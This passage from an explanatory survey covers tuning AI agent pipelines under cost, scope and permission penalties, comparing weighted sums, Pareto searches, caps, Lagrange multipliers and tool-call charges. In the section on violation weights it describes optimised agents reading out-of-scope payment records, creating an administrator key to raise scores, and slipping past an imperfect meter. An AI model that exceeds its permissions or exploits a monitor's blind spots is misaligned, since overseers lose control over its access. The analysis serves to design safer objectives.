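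These results show that a tuner can find much cheaper pipelines without losing much accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about the cost term itself. Unlike AFlow, OneFlow has a reviewer instructed to save money, and its error logs are more detailed. Either could account for much of the difference. The paper also gives no values for the weights α and β, whose effect depends heavily on the unit of cost. On HumanEval, AFlow's pipeline used about 4,700 tokens per question and OneFlow's about 700. If both weights were 1 and C counted tokens per question, the cost term would far outweigh any possible difference in accuracy. If C were in dollars per question, the same two pipelines would differ by 0.0013, equivalent to about an eighth of a percentage point of accuracy, and cost would have almost no effect on the tuning.

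The choice of cost unit can even reverse a ranking. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* also tested running a pipeline as a single conversation in which one model plays every role and can reuse its computation on text it has already processed. With the open model Qwen-3 8B, this raised the AFlow pipeline's input from 2,302 to 3,269 tokens per problem, while the average time fell slightly, from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds. A penalty on tokens would therefore count against the change, while one on seconds would slightly favour it.

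*Cost-Aware Optimization for Agentic Query Execution* (Nie, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum for an agent that answers questions from databases by mixing ordinary queries with calls to a language model. The agent's reward is the quality of its answer minus λ times the total cost of its steps. Careful planning can reduce that cost substantially. For example, to find the eight youngest Japanese Formula 1 drivers in a table without nationalities or birth dates, one plan calls the language model for every driver. Another narrows the list with an ordinary query first and gets the same answer at a twentieth of the cost.

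The method tries different plans for the same question, compares their rewards, and adds the lessons to the agent's prompt as written advice, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. On SWAN, a set of database questions that need outside knowledge, the agent answered 35.4% correctly, more than any system it was compared with. Its language-model operations cost $0.011 per question, while those of a rival agent cost 317 times as much.

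### The option that no weight selects

A weighted sum needs its weight in advance, and it can miss a pipeline at every weight even when no other pipeline beats it on both cost and score. Suppose the shop's tuner has found three support pipelines that cost 2, 10 and 40 cents a ticket and score 0.70, 0.74 and 0.95. No weight makes the 10-cent pipeline the best of the three, although the 2-cent pipeline scores lower and the 40-cent pipeline costs more.

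Let λ be the score that one cent costs. The 10-cent pipeline beats the 2-cent one if the extra 0.04 of score exceeds the charge on 8 extra cents:

0.04 > 8λ, so λ < 0.005

It beats the 40-cent pipeline if the charge on 30 extra cents exceeds the 0.21 of score it gives up:

30λ > 0.21, so λ > 0.007

No weight makes the tuner pick the 10-cent pipeline, because it beats the 2-cent pipeline only at weights below 0.005 and the 40-cent pipeline only at weights above 0.007. At a weight of about 0.0066, the 2-cent and 40-cent pipelines tie with a penalised score of 0.687, and the 10-cent pipeline gets 0.674. The tuner picks the 40-cent pipeline below that weight and the 2-cent pipeline above it. If an owner gradually raises the weight to reduce spending, the cost will drop directly from 40 cents to 2.

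A graph of score against cost shows why. A straight line from the 2-cent pipeline to the 40-cent one passes through a score of 0.753 at 10 cents, and the 10-cent pipeline falls below it. Changing the weight only changes the slope of the line along which the tuner compares pipelines, so at any weight, one of those two pipelines beats any pipeline below the line between them. If the 10-cent pipeline had scored 0.76, some weights would have selected it.

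Missing the 10-cent pipeline may not matter if the shop cares only about average cost and average score. It could send 21% of tickets, chosen at random, to the 40-cent pipeline and the rest to the 2-cent one. The average cost would be 10 cents and the average score 0.753, which is better than the 10-cent pipeline's score. A mixture like this can always do at least as well, on average, as any option that a weighted sum misses.

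But a mixture doesn't help if the shop has a limit for each ticket, or wants customers with the same problem to get the same service. It also works poorly for permissions, because a pipeline that uses payment records on a fifth of tickets still has to hold the credentials for those records.

### Searching for the whole front

A Pareto search keeps all three pipelines so that the owner can compare them before choosing. *EvoFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a population of pipelines. When a question arrives, the tuner retrieves the pipelines whose descriptions match it best, and a language model combines them into a new one. The tuner may then swap the new pipeline's models, prompts or components. It measures the pipeline's performance and cost separately, then decides which pipelines stay in the population, using a rule that favours variety so that simple pipelines survive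 alongside elaborate ones. On the MATH benchmark, the paper reports an accuracy 5.91% higher than AFlow's, with a running cost of $0.51 compared with AFlow's $2.62.

*Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (Wei, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) introduces MOAR, a tuner for pipelines that process large collections of documents, such as contracts or police reports. MOAR starts by running the user's pipeline on 40 sample documents with each of 11 models. It keeps the versions on the Pareto front and prompts a language model for two rewrites of each, one to raise accuracy and one to cut cost.

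To choose which pipeline to rewrite next, MOAR then scores each one by how much it adds to the front. The score is the pipeline's accuracy minus the best accuracy of any other pipeline that costs the same or less. In the shop's example, the 40-cent pipeline would get 0.95 − 0.74 = 0.21 and the 10-cent pipeline 0.74 − 0.70 = 0.04. A 12-cent pipeline with an accuracy of 0.72 would get 0.72 − 0.74 = −0.02. Each pipeline and its rewrites form a branch of a search tree, and MOAR follows the branches with the highest average score after adding a bonus for those it has rarely tried. A limit on the number of rewrites per pipeline keeps MOAR from using its whole budget on variants of one design.

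Next, a language model rewrites the chosen pipeline using one of more than 30 general rules. It might split long documents into pieces, change the model the pipeline uses, or replace a model call with ordinary code, which MOAR counts as free. If the pipeline is in the more accurate half of those tried so far, the instruction is to reduce cost while preserving accuracy. Otherwise, it is to improve accuracy. MOAR runs the result on the 40 documents, updates the front and repeats. It stops after 40 evaluations and returns the whole front.

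The closest rival was ABACUS, another tuner that considers both accuracy and cost. Wei and colleagues could run it on four of their six tasks. All scores are for 100 documents that neither tuner had used:

| Task | Best accuracy, ABACUS | Best accuracy, MOAR | MOAR's cost to match ABACUS's best, relative to ABACUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract clauses from contracts | 0.694 | 0.762 | 0.290 |
| Pick and order game reviews | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.003 |
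| Link medical papers to drug reactions | 0.296 | 0.370 | 1.840 |
| Find and correct errors in clinical notes | 0.536 | 0.742 | 0.046 |

Averaged over these tasks, MOAR's best accuracy was 23% higher than ABACUS's. Wei and colleagues report 27%, which matches the average if the two ABACUS versions of the drug-reaction task are counted separately. They also report that MOAR matched ABACUS at 55% of the cost on average, but the individual figures range from 1/300 of ABACUS's cost to nearly twice as much, so the average is not a reliable estimate for any one task.

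On the contracts task, Wei and colleagues found that accepting a 2.07% drop in accuracy reduced the running cost by 91.34%. An owner who had fixed a low weight on cost in advance, instead of comparing pipelines along the whole accuracy-cost front, might have paid more than ten times as much to avoid that drop without knowing that the cheaper pipeline existed.

*MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to five goals: accuracy, tokens, the number of model calls that must run in sequence, robustness to rewording, and consistency between repeated runs. In each trial, the tuner draws a random set of weights and uses them to build a pipeline one edit at a time. It stores the pipeline's five scores at every step that led to it, and discards a set of scores only if another set is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A user can later enter any weights and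 get a pipeline without a new search.

Lu and colleagues measured each front by its hypervolume, the volume of possible outcomes that the pipelines on it match or beat. MoFlow averaged 24.0 over six benchmarks and the best of six rival tuners averaged 21.7, even though the team tuned the rivals separately for each of the eleven sets of weights in the test. The test sets had only 20 to 50 problems, so small differences on single benchmarks mean little. On software repairs, the front ran from a one-step pipeline that used 25,000 tokens to a four-step one that used 194,000.

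MoFlow stores the full front, but its lookup still ranks the stored results by a weighted sum. If the shop's three pipelines were among them, no weights would make the lookup rank the 10-cent one first, although a person browsing the results could choose it.

A Pareto front also sets no limit on cost or access. The configuration with the highest score is always on the front, because no other configuration beats it on score. Adding permissions as another goal would put compliant pipelines on the front beside the intrusive ones, but somebody would still have to review the front and reject the intrusive ones.

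### The cost of running and the cost of searching

Besides the cost of running a finished pipeline, the search itself costs money, because the tuner has to run every candidate to score it. MOAR's search for the contracts task cost $44, about the same as running its most accurate pipeline on all 510 contracts in the collection. For a set of 733 declassified articles, the search cost $35.40 and a full run cost $1.95. For the drug-reaction papers, the search cost $188 and a full run roughly $4,310. Between 56% and 79% of the pipelines MOAR tried were neither on the final front nor steps on the way to it.

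Whether this matters depends on how often the pipeline will run. If a search costs S and the pipeline then handles N tickets, the full cost per ticket is

C_run + S/N

A $400 search adds 2 cents per ticket if it is spread over 20,000 tickets, which would double the cost of the shop's cheapest pipeline. It adds 0.02 cents per ticket if it is spread over two million.

Finding a whole front usually takes a larger search than finding one pipeline. MoFlow used 132 million tokens to run candidates on a set of competition mathematics problems, while competing methods averaged between 6 and 29 million for each set of weights. An owner who already knows the right weights would therefore use fewer tokens with a competing method. Covering all eleven sets of weights would take those methods between about 60 and 320 million tokens, so MoFlow could use fewer tokens in that case. Lu and colleagues also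 describe a version that predicts results instead of running candidates. It needs only about 3 million tokens, but it was trained on the records of earlier full searches.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-UCT*, put a charge on the search itself. Their tuner also explores a tree of possible pipelines, and at each fork it takes the branch with the highest value of

Q + c√(log(N + 1)/n) − γb

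Q is the average quality of the pipelines tried on that branch. The second term is a bonus for branches with few trials, where N counts visits to the fork, n counts visits to the branch and c sets the size of the bonus. The last term is a weight γ times b, the predicted cost of getting the next complete score from that branch. The tuner saves intermediate results, so b falls once the branch shares steps with pipelines that have already run.

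The penalty affects which pipelines the tuner tests, but not their quality scores. In the question-answering experiments, once the tuner has saved a pipeline's intermediate results, the penalty for testing it again falls to zero, so the tuner judges even an expensive pipeline on quality alone. At the end, the tuner picks the pipeline with the best score on separate validation questions. A team that wanted a pipeline with low running costs would need to add a second penalty for those costs.

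The gains were small. With the same search budget, the tuner averaged 69.57% on HotpotQA questions with the penalty and 68.01% without it, and the version with the penalty did better in all five pairs of runs. However, Li and colleagues had looked at those test questions during development. On GSM8K at the smallest budget, the tuner averaged 93.07% with the penalty and 92.60% without it, and the version with the penalty did better in two of the five pairs, worse in two and the same in one.

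### Caps

A cap leaves the main metric alone and restricts the candidates:

maximise M(c) subject to C(c) ≤ B

where B is the limit. ABACUS works this way. The user can set a budget, and the tuner returns the most accurate plan it can find within it. Wei and colleagues wanted a front from ABACUS for their comparison, so they ran it once without a limit and then with limits of 50%, 25% and 10% of what the first plan cost.

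A series of caps can find options that a weighted sum misses. With a cap of 12 cents, the shop's tuner rejects the 40-cent pipeline and picks the 10-cent one, because 0.74 is more than 0.70. Owners also tend to find a cap easier to state. A manager may know that the budget allows 12 cents a ticket, but not how much of a resolved ticket a cent is worth.

A cap does not penalise spending below it. Suppose the cap is 50 cents and the tuner finds a pipeline that costs 49 cents and scores 0.951. The tuner will choose it over the 40-cent pipeline that scores 0.95, and the shop will pay 9 cents more per ticket for a difference that is probably noise. Even a small penalty, such as subtracting 0.002 from the score for each cent spent, prevents this, because the 49-cent pipeline then scores 0.853 and the 40-cent pipeline scores 0.870.

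A penalty allows a violation that raises the score by more than the penalty subtracts, which matters most for scope. Suppose reading customers' payment records is outside the pipeline's scope, and the tuner subtracts 0.05 from the score of any configuration that does it. The best compliant pipeline scores 0.84, and a pipeline that reads the records scores 0.90. After the penalty, the second pipeline still wins with 0.85. A cap of zero violations would exclude it regardless of its score.

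A price and a hard limit work well together because they suit different things. A price makes sense for tokens, since any quantity is acceptable if it is worth its cost. But the shop does not want to trade access to payment records for resolved tickets at any rate. It could therefore maximise M(c) − λC(c) over only the configurations that stay within scope, with a small price on tokens to discourage waste.

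### How large a weight deters a violation?

Sometimes a designer has to use a price for violations anyway, perhaps because the tuner accepts only a single score. Let M_v be the score of the best configuration that commits the violation, and M₀ the score of the best one that does not. If the meter always catches the violation and charges λ for it, the violating configuration loses when

M_v − λ < M₀, or λ > M_v − M₀

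In the example, λ has to exceed 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. The designer doesn't usually know this gap before the search, but can put a limit on it. If the main metric runs from 0 to 1, the gap can't exceed 1, so when detection is perfect, any weight above 1 is enough and makes the penalty work much like a cap.

Detection is often imperfect. If the meter catches the violation with probability q, the average charge is qλ, and the condition becomes

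λ > (M_v − M₀)/q

With the same gap of 0.06, the weight λ must be above 0.12 if the meter catches half of violations and above 1.2 if it catches a twentieth, so a weight of 1 would be too low in the second case. A designer who doesn't know the gap would need λ above 1/q, where q is the fraction of violations the meter catches. That threshold is 20 for the weaker meter, and no weight is large enough if q is zero.

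When several kinds of violation are possible, the weight has to exceed the largest value of (M_v − M₀)/q among them. A violation that brings a modest gain but is hard to detect can need a higher weight than one that brings a large gain but is easy to detect. Because the tuner keeps whatever scores best after the penalty, it will also tend to select violations that the meter misses.

The formula compares averages, which is reasonable in reinforcement learning, where the penalties average out over many thousands of attempts. A search over configurations may score each candidate only once. If the meter misses a violation on that one check, the candidate keeps its full score, however large λ is. Suppose the tuner tries 20 violating configurations that all score above the best compliant one, and the meter catches each with probability 0.9. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or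 about 88%. Checking each candidate three times and rejecting it after any detection would lower the chance to about 2%, provided that the misses are independent. Repeated checks don't help with a violation that the meter is unable to detect. A cap that relies on the same meter has the same problem, but access controls that make the violation impossible do not.

Averaging the penalty over tickets can make it too small to offset the gain from a violation with lasting benefits. Suppose a configuration creates an administrator key on one ticket in a hundred and uses it to do better on all the others, raising its average score by 0.06. If the tuner averages the penalty over tickets as it does the score, the average penalty is λ/100, so the weight λ must exceed 6 even with perfect detection. The rule that any weight above 1 is enough holds only if the tuner subtracts the full penalty from the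 configuration's overall score. This matters especially for resource acquisition, where one brief action can bring benefits for a long time.

Very high weights have a cost of their own if the meter raises false alarms. Suppose it wrongly charges a compliant configuration with probability f. The violating configuration then loses on average when

λ > (M_v − M₀)/(q − f)

provided that q is greater than f. But a pipeline that does nothing, scores zero and never sets off the meter will beat the compliant one if λ is above M₀/f. With q at 0.5, f at 0.02 and the scores above, the weight must be between 0.125 and 42, which leaves plenty of room. With a poor meter that catches 5% of violations and gives false alarms 4% of the time, the range is from 6 to 21.

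### Letting the weight adjust during training

In reinforcement learning, the designer can set a limit and let training find the weight. The usual starting point is a Markov decision process, a description of a task in terms of its states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and the reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a limit on the average total:

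maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the total reward in a run, C is the total cost, d is the limit and E means the average over runs. A tuner that compares finished configurations can discard any that exceed the limit. Training is harder to constrain this way because it changes a single policy (the model's rule for choosing actions) in many small steps, and each step needs a signal about which direction is better.

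A Lagrange multiplier provides that signal by turning the limit into a price. The combined objective is

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

and training alternates between two updates. It first adjusts the policy to increase R − λC at the current weight. It then measures the average cost C̄ of the latest runs and changes the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C̄ − d))

where η is a small step size. When the policy spends more than the limit, the weight rises, and when it spends less, the weight falls. The weight never drops below zero, so the policy gets no reward for spending money. The rule that Overman and Bayati used to keep a running agent's harm near a target rate has the same form.

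The shop's three pipelines can stand in for policies. Suppose the limit is an average of 10 cents, η is 0.0001 and the weight starts at zero. The 40-cent option wins the first three rounds. It exceeds the limit by 30 cents each time, so the weight climbs to 0.003, 0.006 and then 0.009. The 2-cent option now wins. It is 8 cents under the limit, so the weight falls by 0.0008 a round, and after four rounds the weight is low enough for the 40-cent option to win again. From then on, one expensive round alternates with three or four cheap ones, and the average cost settles near 10 cents.

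The 10-cent option is never chosen, because the method always uses a weighted sum. The method meets the limit on average, through the same mixture of cheap and expensive options as before. If training stopped after an expensive round, the shop would be left with a policy that costs 40 cents a ticket. Real policies change more gradually, but their average over training can still satisfy a limit that the final policy does not.

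The limit can also apply to violations, with a cost of 1 for each run that contains one. A limit of 0.01 then permits violations in 1% of runs, which may be acceptable for a clumsy tool call but not for a leaked customer list. With a limit of zero, the weight rises after every batch in which the meter detects a violation and never comes down, so false alarms will eventually push the policy towards doing nothing. Violations the meter misses don't affect the weight. If it detects only one in five, a policy can break the rule in 5% of its runs and still meet a limit of 1%.

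## What happens when each tool call is charged for?

Researchers have tested charges on tool calls more than any other penalty of this kind, nearly always by training a single language model with reinforcement learning. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes such training as a primary way to teach models to balance success against resource use. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) is closer to tuning a pipeline because it trains one model to coordinate other models and tools. It balances correctness, efficiency and the user's preferences. Most of these methods fix the formula for the charge before training instead of letting a multiplier adjust it during training.

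### A reward that multiplies

An early and much-cited method is OTC, short for optimal tool call-controlled policy optimisation, which Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, introduced. The reward for one attempt at a question is

reward = r_correct × r_tool

where r_correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r_tool falls as the model makes more calls than it needs. In the simpler of two versions,

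r_tool = cos(πm / (2m + c))

where m is the number of calls and c is a constant, which Wang's team set to the maximum number of calls allowed. With a maximum of four, a right answer earns 1 without any calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four. A wrong answer earns nothing, however few calls it took.

The other version compares m with n, the fewest calls that have so far produced a right answer to the same question:

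r_tool = sin(πm / (m + n))

If the model has found a correct answer with two tool calls, another correct answer that uses four earns 0.87. If it has found a correct answer with no calls, the cosine formula applies.

Multiplying the two parts of the reward prevents a wrong answer from getting credit for using few tool calls. When Wang's team added the parts instead, the model increased its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

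They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search engine. The comparison is with Search-R1, a method that rewards only right answers. PPO and GRPO are two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms; the PPO runs used the cosine formula. On a test set called Natural Questions, the results were:

| Model and algorithm | Calls, no charge | Calls, OTC | Accuracy, no charge | Accuracy, OTC |
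|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, PPO | 1.74 | 1.01 | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 1.43 | 1.01 | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 7 billion, PPO | 3.28 | 1.04 | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 1.70 | 0.99 | 39.9% | 44.4% |

The paper's headline figure, up to 68.3% fewer tool calls at comparable accuracy, comes from the 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. The smaller model trained with the same algorithm lost almost five points of accuracy.

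Penalizing tool calls changed which questions were answered correctly, even where average accuracy barely moved. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter PPO model got 6.5% of the questions right that the model trained without it had missed, and missed 6.9% that the other model had got right. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt slightly, telling the model to call tools only when necessary, so some of the drop in calls may come from that instruction rather than the reward.

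### What normalising does to a charge

A fixed penalty for each tool call can teach the model to avoid tools it needs if the penalty is large, or have little effect on training if it is small. Both failures come partly from how GRPO turns rewards into a training signal.

For each question, GRPO samples a group of attempts and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

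Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the shop trains its drafting model this way and the model attempts one ticket four times. A correct reply earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, minus a charge for each call. With a charge of 0.01, the four rewards are 0.98, 0.96, 0 and −0.02. Their mean is 0.48 and their standard deviation is 0.49. The advantages at three levels of charge are:

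| Attempt | No charge | 0.01 per call | 0.3 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 calls | +1.00 | +1.02 | +1.39 |
| Correct, 4 calls | +1.00 | +0.98 | −0.28 |
| Wrong, no calls | −1.00 | −0.98 | +0.28 |
| Wrong, 2 calls | −1.00 | −1.02 | −1.39 |

With the small charge, the two correct attempts differ by only 0.04, while the gap between right and wrong is about 2, so training barely favours the correct attempt with fewer tool calls. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, when the weight on tool economy, α, is small, the advantage equals the accuracy-only advantage plus a term proportional to α. Lowering α to protect accuracy therefore also weakens the incentive to make fewer tool calls, which is the purpose of the charge.

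With the large charge, training favours the wrong reply with no calls over the correct reply with four. At exactly 0.25 per call, the two attempts tie and each has an advantage of zero, so the difference between them has no effect on training.

The danger is greatest early in training, when the model often fails whatever it does. Suppose all four attempts are wrong and make 0, 1, 1 and 2 calls. Only the penalty separates their rewards, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. These are the same for a penalty of 0.3 or 0.01 per call, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Even a tiny penalty can therefore push the model away from tools on questions it cannot yet answer, which may be where it needs them most. OTC's product avoids this because all four wrong attempts get a reward of zero.

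The product doesn't help when every attempt is right. If four correct attempts make 1, 1, 1 and 2 calls, the first three each have an advantage of +0.58 and the last has −1.73, again whatever the size of the charge. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) uses the term "sign reversal" for a correct answer getting a negative advantage. Any charge that separates correct attempts must put at least one of them below the average, but −1.73 penalizes a single extra call more heavily than a wrong answer was penalized in the mixed group.

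The effect of a single penalty weight therefore varies widely between questions. A weight of 0.01 has almost no effect on questions the model gets right half the time, but it provides the entire training signal on questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong. This makes choosing a weight even harder.

*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports tool avoidance in a 27-billion-parameter model, trained with a conventional efficiency reward as a baseline for the paper's own method. Partway through training, the model drifted towards making no calls at all. Once every attempt in a group makes the same number of calls, the penalty no longer distinguishes between them, so it does nothing to move the model back towards using tools.

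### Proposed repairs

Yan's team object to combining accuracy and the tool-call penalty in a single reward. Their method computes an accuracy advantage across all attempts and a tool-efficiency advantage across only the correct ones, using a reward of 1/(T + 1) for T calls. If fewer than two attempts are correct, the tool-efficiency advantage is zero. Training combines the two with weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for tool efficiency.

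On the shop's mixed group, this gives about +1.15 to the correct attempt with fewer calls and +0.85 to the one with more, a gap of 0.30 compared with 0.04 under the small charge. Both wrong attempts get −1, so neither gains from making fewer calls. When all four attempts are correct, the one with an extra call gets about −0.26 instead of −1.73.

Yan and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude in *Act Wisely* that combined rewards fundamentally fail to curb needless calls. OTC uses a combined reward and cut calls by two-thirds in its best case. On the shop's mixed group, its product gives the correct attempts +1.14 and +0.85, nearly the same as the separated version. Their derivation applies to a small charge added to the accuracy reward. Their experiment on the weight compares their method with using no charge, rather than with a combined reward, so it cannot settle the question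 either.

Another fix, from Fang and Sun, makes the penalty depend on how hard the question is, measured by the share of the group's attempts that fail. They penalize only correct attempts, and only when more than a fifth of the group succeeds. They also limit how far the penalty can move an advantage, so it can take away at most about nine-tenths of what a correct answer gained for accuracy. When the whole group is correct, the accuracy advantage is zero and the penalty shrinks to a small constant.

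To test the limit, they folded the same difficulty-based charge into a single reward and compared the two on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could call a Python interpreter once per problem:

| Training | Calls, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Calls, AIME 2025 | Accuracy, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0.90 | 26.7% | 0.97 | 26.7% |
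| Charge in a single reward | 0.33 | 30.0% | 0.27 | 20.0% |
| Charge with the limit | 0.50 | 33.3% | 0.70 | 26.7% |

The single reward reduced tool calls much more, and its training became unstable after about 1,100 steps. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence, because a single problem changes accuracy by 3.3 points.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, noticed that a group of attempts may contain none that managed without tools. Training then has no evidence on whether the question needed them. In each group of 16 attempts, they disable the tools in at least two. They then multiply the reward by

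d + (1 − d)ε

where d is the share of attempts that fail, and ε starts at 1 and falls with each call beyond the fewest that any correct attempt needed. Say an answer's extra calls bring ε down to 0.6. If 14 of the 16 attempts succeed, the answer keeps 65% of its reward. If only two succeed, it keeps 95%, so the model can go on trying its tools on hard questions at little cost.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised the average score on four sets of knowledge questions from 46.8 with plain GRPO to 51.6, while calls per question fell from 2.87 to 2.08. On five sets of mathematics problems, the score rose from 60.2 to 63.5, but calls did not fall (0.96 per question with GRPO and 0.99 with the method). The method also changes how much weight training gives to individual words, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the charge.

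The methods described so far judge an attempt against the model's other attempts. Ye and colleagues consider this a problem for OTC because its reference point, the fewest calls that led to a right answer, moves as the model changes. They instead fix a budget for each training task in advance. A second model reduces a known successful run to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the budget. One more call then uses a third of the budget on a three-step task and a tenth on a ten-step task.

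They guard against avoidance in three ways:

- The formula keeps every failed attempt below every successful one, whatever the number of calls.
- An attempt that never found the evidence a task requires pays for the gap as if it had made more calls. A model that guesses correctly without looking anything up pays a full budget.
- Each group also includes the known successful run, so that when most attempts fail, training still has a working example to pull towards.

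The number of tool calls stayed well above zero throughout training at all three model sizes tested. A reward for gathering evidence could encourage models to make calls only to earn the reward.

### Does the charge cost accuracy?

The evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from researchers comparing their own method with a rival's. Fang and Sun report that OTC loses accuracy on AIME while AdaTIR does not. Both results are for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but the conditions differed. The OTC figures match those published by Wang's team for a model allowed three calls per problem. They show a drop from 23.3% to 20.0% on both years' exams, or one problem out of 30. Fang and Sun allowed AdaTIR and its uncharged baseline only one call, and started from an instruction-tuned version of the model. AdaTIR gained two problems in one year and none in the other. These results don't show which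 method would do better under the same conditions.

The best evidence that a charge can raise accuracy is the weight experiment in *Act Wisely*, where the starting model and the training data stayed the same. The model had 8 billion parameters and answered questions about images, with code, text search and image search as tools. Accuracy on the five test sets was:

| Weight on tool economy | V* Bench | HRBench 4K | HRBench 8K | CharXiv | MathVista |
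|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no charge) | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

With a tool-call penalty weighted at 0.15, accuracy was higher than with no penalty on all five test sets. At 0.20, accuracy was lower than at 0.15 on all five, but still higher than with no penalty on four. The useful range looks narrow, and the weight of 0.15 did best on the same test sets that the paper uses for its main results. The paper also reports that the rate of tool use fell from 98% to 2%.

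*ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used OTC's formula with models that check scientific claims against tables, charts and figures. After training, all five models did better on both benchmarks than the same models reasoning without tools. So a model can learn to use tools well even when calls are penalized. But the reward also covered format, length and failed calls, and the tools were new, so it is hard to tell from this gain what the penalty contributed.

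Yan's team suggest that making fewer calls helps because needless tool results add noise that disrupts otherwise sound reasoning. Fang and Sun suggest that the model learns to do work itself that it used to delegate to tools. When they disabled tools, AdaTIR scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than the model trained without a penalty on tool calls.

Charging for tool calls has limits when the model doesn't already know the answer. When Fang and Sun applied their method to search questions, calls fell only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question. Ye and colleagues found that their 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on questions that require combining several sources, while their smaller and larger models maintained or improved theirs.

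### Rewriting the tools instead of the model

The experiment closest to tuning a pipeline comes from Netflix. In *AT-AT*, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) left the models unchanged and had a coding agent rewrite the tools. The agent reads the logs and scores of earlier runs, looks for recurring failures, and edits the tools' descriptions and, where permitted, their code. It makes one pass and does not search over many candidates.

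The stated objective is task success, with no term for cost. Calls fell anyway on all three of the company's internal tool servers where the team tried it. Only descriptions changed there. A language model judged each answer against a checklist of three to seven points, and the content score is the share of the checklist it met:

| Server | Test tasks | Tool calls | Tasks passed | Content score |
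|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 10 | 176 → 133 | 80.0% → 80.0% | 88.3% → 80.0% |
| Chat archive | 5 | 121 → 86 | 0% → 0% | 37.7% → 36.7% |
| Engineering guidance | 11 | 114 → 76 | 54.5% → 72.7% | 64.7% → 69.0% |

On the engineering server, every measure improved. On the other two, calls fell by about a quarter and content scores fell slightly, though with so few tasks the lower scores may be noise. A tuner that used the pass rate as its main metric and penalized each call would have counted the new descriptions as a clear gain on the developer server, where the pass rate stayed the same and calls fell by 24%. It would not have taken the lower content scores into account.

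Clearer tools did not always make runs cheaper. On a benchmark of simulated airline customer service, the average cost of a run rose from 6.2 to 6.8 cents.

In the benchmark's telecom tasks, the coding agent could also change code, and it added a tool that looks up a line by phone number. In one task, a service agent without this tool had to ask the customer which line was affected and then look up two lines. With the tool, the agent found the right line in one call. Adding a tool thus reduced the number of calls. The new tool returned data that the old ones could already reach, so it did not widen the agent's access, but the number of calls would have been the same if it had.

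### Fewer calls and narrower reach

A penalty on each tool call reduces how often a model uses outside systems. If the shop's pipeline makes fewer calls, it sends fewer customer details to an outside search engine and has fewer chances to change an order by mistake. But the penalty removes the calls that add least to the score, so the pipeline still looks up payment records when that resolves a ticket.

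The charge also depends on the number of calls, regardless of how much information each one retrieves. Wang and colleagues describe an OTC model that made fewer calls by requesting more information in each query. This is good practice with a search engine, but for the shop it could mean one call that returns a customer's entire order history, which would incur a smaller charge than three calls that each return one order.

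A model trained to call a tool less often still has access to it. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter AdaTIR model called its Python interpreter about 0.02 times per question, compared with 0.83 for the same model trained without a penalty for tool calls. The AdaTIR model could still run any program the interpreter allowed. A prompt unlike the training questions, or an instruction hidden in a document, might make it call the interpreter more often again.

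Low use can still help an owner decide which permissions to withdraw. Fang and Sun's test with the tools switched off suggests a way to check. If the shop's pipeline rarely consults the payment records and handles fresh tickets just as well without access to them, the owner can revoke the credentials. The test tickets would have to include the rare disputes that require those records. Revoking the credentials, not charging for calls, would limit what the pipeline can access.

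## Can permissions and side effects be measured well enough to charge for?

A penalty on tool calls doesn't reduce what a pipeline can access, so an objective meant to narrow that access has to penalize it directly. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that a process should have only the authority its current task needs. To use this rule in an objective, a tuner needs a number for how far a configuration's access exceeds that minimum.

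An action alone doesn't determine how large its penalty should be. Deleting an order record is correct when a customer asks the shop to remove a duplicate order, but a serious overreach when the customer asks where a parcel is. A flat penalty on deletions would punish the pipeline for correctly removing the duplicate. The measurement has to compare the pipeline's authority in each run with the authority that run's task required.

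How easily permissions can be measured also depends on whether the penalty counts those a pipeline holds or those it uses. An engineer can list a pipeline's credentials before running any test, but must run the pipeline to see how it uses them, and that use varies from ticket to ticket.

### An envelope for each task

Alexander Tu and Michael Tu built a detailed meter for authority in use, in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*. They trained a single language model by reinforcement learning and did not search over pipeline configurations. Each task has a sufficient-authority envelope, which records how much of each of six kinds of authority the task reasonably needs. A program called the broker, which the model cannot see, scores every action on the same six scales:

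1. Before an action runs, the broker reads the command, its file paths and the breadth of its arguments, and scores the authority it asks for.
2. The broker blocks the action or runs it in a restricted container or a resettable service.
3. It scores the action again from its effects, using changes to files, records of running processes and the services' own data.
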